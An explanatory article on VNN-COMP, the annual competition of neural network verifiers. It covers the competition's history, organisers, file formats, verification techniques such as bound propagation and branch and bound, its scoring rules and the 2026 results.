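# VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition

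## What is VNN-COMP, and who runs it?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, is an annual contest between software tools called verifiers. Each verifier receives a neural network and a statement about its behaviour, and has a fixed time to prove the statement or find an input for which it is false. Researchers, most of them at universities, have run the contest since 2020. The seventh edition ended in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes its rules and results.

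### Testing and verification

People usually check a neural network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. This doesn't show how the network behaves on other inputs, and the sample is always a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, a computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one, a change no viewer would notice, there are about 3^3072 possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Verification uses a proof to cover the whole set instead of testing a sample.

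The property a verifier has to prove is that, for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a set S of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input x in X for which f(x) falls outside S. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same class to an image x₀ and to every image whose pixel values all lie within a small distance ε of the corresponding values in x₀.

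One of the competition's standard benchmarks contains 45 small neural networks that issue turn advisories for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder. It has 300 neurons in six hidden layers, all using the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network issues the advisory with the lowest score. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. The third requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed.

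That property, one of the 45 networks and a time limit of 116 seconds make up what the competition calls an instance. A benchmark is a set of related instances. ACAS Xu has 186, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six more checked on one network each. The limit is 116 seconds because 186 runs of that length just fit into the six hours that the rules allow a benchmark.

Verifiers receive the question upside down. The file that accompanies the network describes a counterexample, and the verifier has to determine whether one exists. For the ACAS Xu property it looks roughly like this, with a0 and b0 standing for numbers:

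```
; hold each input X0 ... X4 within its range
(assert (>= X0 a0))
(assert (<= X0 b0))
; ... the same for X1 to X4
; Y0, "clear of conflict", has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

SAT (satisfiable) means that some input meets all these conditions at once, so the property fails. UNSAT means that no input does, so the property holds. A SAT verdict comes with such an input, which anyone can check by running it through the network. UNSAT verdicts in the competition have so far come without comparable evidence, so users have to trust the verifier.

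A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. Tools can lack either. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal 2026 entry, is incomplete because it answers "unknown" whenever its estimates of the network's outputs are too loose. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, may answer UNSAT after searching only part of the input set, and its author describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound. A complete verifier can still be too slow for VNN-COMP, where it scores no points for an instance that takes it a day. The first checks of the ACAS Xu properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

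### From a Stanford symposium to Lisbon

The organisers trace the competition to a symposium on the verification of neural networks that AAAI, a learned society for artificial intelligence, held at Stanford University on 25–27 March 2019. It had no contest. The archive of vnn-list, the field's mailing list, contains the call for the first one, dated 28 February 2020, as part of a workshop on the same subject. (The competition's website counts from 2019 and so arrives at eight years, where the reports count seven editions.)

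The organisers later added much of what makes the results comparable. They introduced common file formats and hardware in 2021, and in 2022 they began using an automated evaluation that required each team to supply complete installation scripts (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The split into two scored tracks dates from 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

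Since 2021 the competition has been associated with the International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference on proving software and hardware correct. VNN-COMP 2022 presented its results alongside FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning. FoMLAS then merged with another workshop, WOLVERINE, to form the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which is held alongside CAV and has hosted the competition since 2024.

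*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the ninth SAIV, while Ladner and colleagues call the same meeting the third. Both are right, because the first count includes the older FoMLAS workshop, which held its second edition in 2019 and its third in 2020, while the second includes only meetings under the name SAIV, which began in 2024. The 2025 proceedings use both counts, with "Second International Symposium" on the title page and "eighth" in the *Preface* (Giacobbe and Lukina, 2026).

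### Organisers, sponsors and purpose

The 2026 report has nine authors. Tobias Ladner works at the Technical University of Munich, Konstantin Kaulen at RWTH Aachen University, Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University, and Taylor Johnson and Ben Wooding at Vanderbilt University. Edoardo Manino works at the University of Manchester, ThanhVu Nguyen at George Mason University, Haoze Wu at Amherst College and VMware Research, and Julien Girard-Satabin at CEA List, a French public research institute. Several of them also enter tools in the competition.

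In March 2026, the VNN-COMP website gave a different list, with Johnson and Bak as general chairs and nine others responsible for evaluation, benchmarks, the report and the papers. Four of those nine (Christopher Brix, Hai Duong, Thomas Flinkow and Lukas Koller) are not named as authors on the 2026 report. The list also lacked Girard-Satabin and Wooding, who had signed the February call as publicity chair. The eleven people listed are exactly those who wrote the 2025 report, so the page had probably carried over the previous year's committee. The 2026 report's author list therefore looks like the better guide to the 2026 committee, although authorship is not the same as a seat on it.

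The sponsors pay for computing time. They were CEA List and MathWorks (the maker of MATLAB) in 2025, and MathWorks and SafeIntelligence in 2026. The report also acknowledges research grants from the US Air Force, the US National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation.

Ladner and colleagues say the competition aims to compare verification methods objectively "in terms of scalability and speed". They add that its founders wanted to bring researchers together and help shape the field's direction. They motivate the work with safety-critical uses such as robotics and autonomous vehicles, where certification needs guarantees. The competition's website makes a broader claim, describing it as a hub in a "critical area of AI safety and trustworthiness". Ranking tools fairly can provide an objective comparison, but the competition's contribution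 to safety depends on which networks and properties the tools verify.

### One year's cycle

Wooding sent out the 2026 call on 21 February. His timetable scheduled a kickoff meeting for 2 April, final rules for 1 May, new benchmarks for 8 May and the vote on them for 29 May. Teams were to finish their tools by 30 June; Ladner and colleagues write that teams had submitted them by mid-July. Eleven teams entered thirteen tools, because Vanderbilt and Stony Brook entered two each.

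Members of the community, including the tool teams, propose the benchmarks. A proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a script that generates instances from a random seed. The proposer also sets the time limit for each instance, within a total of six hours per benchmark. The organisers do not seem to apply that cap strictly, since the 2026 statistics include one benchmark with 15 hours of time limits and another with 11.5. In 2025, teams had to finalise their tools' settings before the final instances became public, which made it harder to tune a tool to those instances.

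The participating teams then vote on the proposed benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. In 2026, every proposal received at least one vote, so all were scored, with 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 6 in the extended track. Together they contained 3,618 instances.

The organisers, not the teams, run the tools. They rent machines from Amazon Web Services, and each team picks one of three types that cost about the same:

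| Machine | Processor cores (virtual) | Memory | Graphics processor | Tools using it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |

Equal cost is a sensible way to keep the comparison fair for methods that need different hardware, though ten of the thirteen tools ran on the same machine. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time on trivial networks and adjust the time limits accordingly. Start-up took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds in 2026, a real handicap on a benchmark that allows 20 seconds per instance.

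The evaluation is expensive, since a tool that used all the time allowed on every instance would occupy a machine for 147.5 hours. Partly for that reason, the organisers published their evaluation platform in 2026 so that teams can rehearse on their own servers, and they are considering leaving Amazon's cloud. They presented the results at SAIV on 24 July and put the benchmarks and raw results in public repositories. Since 2025, teams have also been able to publish a short peer-reviewed paper on their tool or benchmark in the symposium's proceedings.

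### ONNX and VNN-LIB

All thirteen tools must be able to read the same files to attempt the same instance. The competition uses ONNX for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties. ONNX is a widely used format that stores a trained network as a graph of operations together with its weights. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. The ACAS Xu lines above follow its conventions: names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. The network stays in its ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) defend this separation in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, arguing that it lets the verifier work on the file that runs in deployment rather than on a translation of it.

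They are much less happy with the rest of version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools came to accept slightly different languages. Even experts describe version 1.0 differently. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it could not express, while Roy and colleagues credit both versions with the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 also had no formal semantics, which would define the exact mathematical problem each file represents. Without that definition, nobody can prove that a verifier solves the problem correctly.

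It also covered only one network with one input and one output. Proposers got around this by modifying their networks. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, compares the network's output with a linear function of its input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output. Such changes work, but the tool then verifies a network slightly different from the one that someone would deploy.

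Version 2.0, which its developers announced on 14 December 2025, lets a file declare several networks, or the same network several times. Monotonicity is a good example. To show that raising one input never lowers an output, a verifier has to compare two runs of one network, and the file can now ask for a counterexample directly:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))
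(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1,5])
  (declare-output W real [1,5]))
(assert (<= X[0,0] V[0,0]))
; ... the other four inputs are equal
(assert (> Y[0,0] W[0,0]))
```

The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same network, so the verifier can reuse results about one for the other. A similar keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. A file can also describe networks with several inputs or outputs (an image plus its metadata, say) and put conditions on values inside the network. The grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so a power-grid benchmark that needs those functions must still include them in its network.

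The word `real` in the example means that the property is about exact real numbers. Many verifiers reason about these, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so a proof about the exact function can fail for the program that runs. In version 2.0, whoever writes a property must either name a number format, such as `float32`, to ask about the rounded computation, or write `real` and accept that the answer may be unsound for the running program.

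Another difficulty was that ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore defined VNN-LIB in terms of an abstract interface that lists what any network format must supply. The details are specified separately for each ONNX version. They checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant.

In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions. Four in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, including one that tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity. The tools handled most of the new files and used version 1.0 where the new files contained a construct they did not support. The organisers aim to drop the old version in 2027.

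## How do the competing tools prove a property of a neural network?

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. In any region of inputs where no ReLU switches between the two, the network is a linear function. A tool can check a property there by solving one linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Fast algorithms exist for this. But a network can have an enormous number of such regions, and the tools differ mainly in how they avoid checking them one at a time.

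### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so n of them produce up to 2^n cases. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, the maximum is about 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known algorithm can quickly find one or rule one out for every network.

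The proof translates 3SAT, a classic hard problem of logic, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) for each clause, which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. The formula has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes these results add up to the number of clauses, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3SAT formula quickly.

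However, network inputs are real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange found in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that the original proof mishandled values close to, but not exactly, 0 or 1. The proof also lacked an argument that every false property has a counterexample short enough to write down. They repaired both gaps and showed that the problem stays hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

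Having few inputs doesn't help much either. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved results which imply that, under standard assumptions, no verification algorithm can run in time polynomial in the network's size with the same degree for any number of inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer.

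These are worst cases, and the networks people verify are often easier. Katz and colleagues observed that after their tool had split about 10% of the ReLUs into cases, the resulting bounds often fixed the phase (active or inactive) of all the others. Even so, proving the third ACAS Xu property on 42 networks took 52,080 splits and nearly eight hours.

### From interval bounds to α-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, the competition's most successful tool, combines cheap bounds with case splitting. A network with one ReLU is enough to show how:

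f(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.25, for x between −1 and 1, with the property f(x) > 0.

The property is true, because f(x) equals 0.5|x| + 0.25 and so never falls below 0.25.

The simplest approach is interval arithmetic. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the lowest values gives 0 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which is too low to prove the property. No input produces this value, since −0.5x reaches −0.5 only at x = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

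CROWN keeps that information by replacing the ReLU with a straight line below it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) ≥ αx, and therefore

f(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.25.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.25 − |α − 0.5| on the interval. With α = 0 the minimum is −0.25, the same as before. With α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.25, which proves the property. The version called α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent, computing how the bound changes with α and moving α in the direction that raises it. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still correct if the search stops early, though the bound may be looser.

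In a larger network, each ReLU has an input z with known limits l and u. If l ≥ 0, the verifier replaces the ReLU by z, and if u ≤ 0, by zero. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The verifier uses it wherever the ReLU's output has a negative weight, because a larger ReLU value there lowers the result. The verifier works backwards from the network's output, substituting lines for ReLUs and multiplying by each layer's weights, until it has a lower bound a·x + c in terms of the inputs. If every input can vary by up to ε around x₀, the minimum of that expression is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|), where d is the number of inputs. The verifier finds the limits l and u by the same procedure, treating a hidden neuron as the output.

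### Branch and bound

On harder instances, the bound stays below zero even with the best slopes. The verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU, treats its active and inactive cases as separate problems, and splits again wherever a bound is still too low.

Suppose the toy verifier could not adjust α. It would split the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In the case x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x, and f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25. But bound propagation takes the minimum over the whole interval from −1 to 1, and gets −0.25 at x = −1, which is outside this case. The toy verifier could fix this by shortening the interval to run from 0 to 1. But in a real network, the split is a condition on a hidden neuron that depends on many inputs, so the inputs that meet the condition rarely form a box.

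Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Where x ≥ 0, βx is never negative, so subtracting it can only lower the function:

f(x) ≥ 0.5x + 0.25 − βx = (0.5 − β)x + 0.25.

With β = 0.5, the bound is 0.25 over the whole interval. In the case x ≤ 0, f(x) = −0.5x + 0.25, and adding 0.5x gives 0.25 again. The property therefore holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

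Each split ReLU gets its own β, and the verifier improves all the α and β values together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed limits l and u, the best values give the same bound as a linear program. If no input satisfies a combination of splits, the bound can grow without limit, and the verifier can discard that case. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the bound is exact, so the method is complete.

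Bound propagation is faster than solving linear programs because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very quickly, and because the verifier can process many branches in one batch. Solvers for linear programs are hard to parallelise in this way. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on robustness properties of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, with a limit of one hour per property. On one network, it averaged 208,000 branches and 118 seconds per property and ran out of time on three of 100. In an earlier paper, which used different hardware, a verifier based on linear programs had averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds and had run out of time on 36.

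### Cutting planes and clipping

Since the lines enclose each ReLU separately, the relaxed problem allows combinations of values that no input produces. Cutting planes are extra inequalities that exclude some of them. Each unstable ReLU has a number p that is 1 if it is active and 0 if not. In the relaxed problem, p can take any value from 0 to 1. If branch and bound has already proved the property for the case where ReLUs 1 and 2 are both active, any counterexample must satisfy p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. This inequality excludes relaxed solutions such as p₁ = p₂ = 0.7, and the verifier can use it in all the remaining branches. α,β-CROWN derives cuts from finished branches with a component called BICCOS.

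*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer technique, clipping, which uses information that verifiers had been discarding whenever a bound failed. With α = 0, the toy network's bound is −0.5x + 0.25. This bound doesn't prove the property on the whole interval, but it is positive for every x below 0.5, so any counterexample must lie between 0.5 and 1. On that shorter interval, the ReLU is always active and f(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 is at least 0.5, which proves the property without any splits.

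"Relaxed clipping" applies this idea to the input box, shrinking it with a formula that needs no solver. "Complete clipping" works on the limits of selected hidden neurons. It minimises the neuron's linear bound a·x + c over the box, subject to a known inequality g·x + h ≤ 0, and again uses a multiplier:

maximise over β ≥ 0 the minimum over the box of (a + βg)·x + c + βh.

Only one number, β, is left to optimise, and the verifier can find its exact best value by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several inequalities, the verifier updates one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for this method and 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, with similar accuracy.

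Both methods were tried on benchmarks from the competition: lsnc, which concerns the stability of neural-network controllers, and nn4sys, which contains networks used in databases and other computer systems.

| Benchmark | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with complete clipping | Time without clipping | Time with relaxed clipping | Time with complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
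| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

The paper's headline result is the 96% cut in subproblems on lsnc, but the time there fell by only about a quarter, and on nn4sys complete clipping increased the total time. (The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition's machines, so they are only roughly comparable.) The number of proved instances stayed at 40 on lsnc and 194 on nn4sys, and rose only from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu. Still, the 139 ACAS Xu proofs took two and a half minutes in total, while one property took eight hours in 2017.

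Clipping helped more on harder problems. On 200 instances with CIFAR-100 images, it raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126, or to 131 when combined with BICCOS. The benefit was clearest for a stability property of a simulated quadrotor over a large range of starting states. α,β-CROWN finished in 29 hours with complete clipping, but had not finished after three days without clipping or with relaxed clipping alone.

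### Constraint solving and learning from conflicts

Marabou, a well-known verifier that did not enter in 2026, grew out of Reluplex and treats the network as a system of constraints. Every ReLU's input and output are separate variables. Linear equations connect the layers, and each ReLU adds the condition that its output equals max(0, input). Reluplex looked for values that satisfied the linear equations while allowing some ReLU conditions to fail, then repaired the failures one by one. It split a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times.

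*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes the current version, which instead uses a procedure called DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLU conditions and tries to bring the total to zero. If it succeeds, the values describe a real run of the network, and Marabou has found a counterexample. If not, Marabou splits the ReLU that seems to affect the total most. Marabou now also runs CROWN-style bound propagation at every new branch, and it can pass the whole problem to Gurobi. Its search therefore now resembles α,β-CROWN's, although it runs on ordinary processors and does more reasoning per branch.

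NeuralSAT adapts its search method from solvers for logical formulas. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) represents the phase of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable. A logic engine chooses phases, and a second component uses bounds to check whether a counterexample with those phases is still possible. If it isn't, NeuralSAT works out which choices caused the conflict and records a rule against combining them. Suppose it has fixed the phases of eight ReLUs, and the conflict depends only on the second and the fifth. The rule excludes that pair of phases from the rest of the search, whereas plain branch and bound could meet the same conflict repeatedly under different choices for the other six. NeuralSAT can also restart the search and keep its rules, which helps if the early choices were poor.

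### Lookahead branching

The order of splits affects all of these tools, because a poor choice near the top of the search tree means repeating much of the same work in both branches below it. BaBSR, a common heuristic, scores each unstable ReLU by a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, takes the ReLUs with the best scores, simulates splitting each one, and chooses the one that improves the bound most.

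In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues simulated two levels of splits instead of one. To limit the computation, they did this only near the top of the tree, where a good choice saves the most work. In Marabou, they tested ten candidates at each of the first five levels. If a split fixed the phases of *a* more ReLUs in one branch and *b* more in the other, its score was *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favours balanced splits, so fixing five ReLUs in each branch scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other scores only 0.8. The simulation can also yield a lemma. If another ReLU is active in both branches, it is always active, so Marabou never has to split it.

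Marabou had 30 minutes per instance in tests comparing lookahead with BaBSR and with pseudo-impact, Marabou's own heuristic. The properties in the NAP benchmark cover broad regions of input defined by patterns of active neurons, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The table shows how many instances Marabou solved.

| Benchmark | Instances | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
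|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The abstract's "up to 57% more solved instances" is the rise from 30 to 47 on NAP. That gain looks fragile, because when Davis and colleagues changed the depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6, lookahead solved only 36 instances, a gain of 20%. (The main text gives the depth as 2, so the 5 probably counts the levels of the tree at which lookahead was on.) Simulation also takes time. It slowed one easy NAP instance from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, though the time for a hard NN4Sys instance fell from 538 seconds to 66.

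Lookahead helped α,β-CROWN less, because that verifier already had FSB. Davis and colleagues used lookahead with 15 candidates for the first five rounds of branching and FSB after that. Across six image benchmarks, this solved two more instances than FSB alone. On the true properties that needed branch and bound, it was 15% to 24% faster. They didn't use the lemmas here, because with α-CROWN a tighter limit on one neuron can loosen the bounds on others, which invalidates the argument behind the lemmas. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), a follow-up by two of the team, derives lemmas throughout the search and adapts them to both verifiers. It reports proving up to 34% more instances UNSAT.

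### Zonotopes and star sets

PyRAT, from CEA List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, work forwards from the set of allowed inputs. For each layer in turn, they compute a set that contains every value the layer can produce. If the final set contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds.

The sets are zonotopes, which consist of a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, with every multiplier between −1 and 1. For the toy network, write x = e₁. Between −1 and 1 the ReLU lies in the band from 0.5x to 0.5x + 0.5, so the tool can write it as 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₂ is the unknown position within the band. Adding −0.5x + 0.25 cancels e₁ and leaves 0.5 + 0.25e₂, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. This range is exact, but the method does better here than it usually would, because the band's slope happens to match the network's weight.

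When the final set is too large, both tools split the problem into smaller ones. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that PyRAT divides the input box on small networks and splits ReLUs on larger ones, which makes it complete for ReLU networks. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time. It also works back from the unacceptable outputs to enclose the inputs that could cause them, and then examines only those inputs.

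NNV and nnenum, from Vanderbilt and Stony Brook, use star sets. A star set is like a zonotope, except that its multipliers can also be constrained by further linear inequalities. To split cases exactly, the tool only has to add an inequality, such as e₁ ≥ 0 for the active case of the toy network. It can then follow each case through the network without approximation, and the union of the final sets is the exact set of possible outputs. However, finding the limits of a star set requires solving linear programs, and the number of sets can double at every unstable ReLU, so both tools begin with coarser sets and use exact ones only when necessary. With exact sets, NNV can compute every counterexample to a false property, while other tools stop at one. For the largest networks, NNV also has a statistical method, which Ladner and colleagues describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees.

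### Searching for counterexamples

Tight bounds can't prove a false property, so most tools look for a counterexample first. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers originally used to attack image classifiers. PGD starts from an allowed input and takes a step in the direction in which f falls fastest. If the step leaves the allowed set, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. It then repeats the process from the new point.

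If the toy network's constant were −0.1 instead of 0.25, the property would fail for every x between −0.2 and 0.2. PGD starting at 0.8 with steps of 0.35 would move to 0.45 and then to 0.1, where f(x) = −0.05. Running the network on 0.1 would confirm the SAT verdict.

In larger networks, PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step increases f, even though a counterexample exists elsewhere. Tools therefore often restart it from other points, but a failed search still doesn't prove that there is no counterexample. In the experiments of Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first tried an attack, then computed bounds without splitting, and started branch and bound only if neither gave an answer.

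For some instances, the tools find neither a counterexample nor a proof. Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on 200 CIFAR-100 instances, and the property could hold for at most 168 of them. Their best combination of methods proved 131, leaving 37 undecided.

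## Who has won, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

A tool earns 10 points for every correct verdict, SAT or UNSAT, and loses 150 for every wrong one. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the scaled scores.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances. Tool A answers 80 correctly and leaves the rest unanswered, which gives 800 points. Tool B answers 95 correctly but gets two wrong, which gives 950 − 300 = 650. A's score is 100 and B's is 81.25, although B answered more instances correctly. One error cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. Speed matters only for meeting the time limit, since the organisers no longer give a bonus for fast answers.

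Because every benchmark counts equally, an error lowers a tool's score more on a small benchmark than on a large one. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, a leading tool loses about 1.5 of its 100 points if it makes an error in place of a correct answer. On cersyve, which has 12, it loses all 100, because eleven correct answers and one error add up to −40 and the organisers count a negative total as zero. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 by 65.4 points, so a single error on cersyve would have put it second.

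### Winners since 2021

The 2020 edition had no ranking, and teams ran their tools on their own computers. α,β-CROWN has won every edition since. In 2021 VeriNet, from Imperial College London, came second. The top three in later years were:

| Year | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT |
| 2024 | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou |
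| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |

Marabou did not appear in the 2025 or 2026 rankings. It runs on ordinary processors, which used to be less of a handicap. In the 2024 ranking by Brix and colleagues, the tools in second to fifth place all ran without a graphics processor. In 2026 the top eight all used one, including PyRAT, which had not used one in either of the previous two years.

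Rankings below first place can change quickly. NeuralSAT came last of eight in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, so unless the 2026 entry wasn't updated, the tool stayed the same while its rivals and the benchmarks changed.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved (UNSAT) | Counterexamples (SAT) | Wrong |
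|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
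| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the track's 3,373 instances, which were divided into 24 benchmarks. One table in the report credits Vibecheck with 25 benchmarks, but its results on the 24 published benchmarks add up to its total of 3,108 solved instances, so the 25 looks like a counting error with no effect on the score.

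The top four stay in the same order if tools are ranked by solved instances instead of score. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent that entered only 11 benchmarks, would rise from seventh to fifth. The extended track had the same top three, with α,β-CROWN scoring the maximum of 600, Vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

The surprise is Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the known techniques (bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, optimised ReLU slopes) with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new". It solved only 56 fewer instances than the winner. More than half of its 65-point deficit came from one benchmark, on traffic signs, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. The same group's older tool, nnenum,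 finished eleventh.

Two months of work with a coding agent were enough to overtake tools that research groups had been developing for years. The conditions were favourable, though, because Bak is an expert in the field, the methods were in published papers, and the developers could measure each change on benchmarks from earlier years.

Simple methods can solve many of the competition's instances. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It solved 1,551 instances, about half the winner's 3,164. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the advantage of the advanced methods is mostly in proving true properties.

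Even that comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, both of which use small colour images, had removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either. On malbeware, a malware benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, and Kaulen argues that such an easy benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress.

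### What counts as a wrong answer

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count an UNSAT verdict as correct unless another tool answers SAT and supplies a valid counterexample.

By this standard, twelve of the thirteen tools gave 24,126 correct answers and 180 wrong ones in 2026, an error rate of 0.7%. Agate, an early prototype by David Shriver, accounts for the other 955 errors. Shriver attributes its invalid counterexamples to a bug he introduced at the last minute. Agate had 661 errors on safeNLP, where the leading tools found counterexamples for 662 instances, so it probably detected nearly all the false properties but output invalid counterexamples for them.

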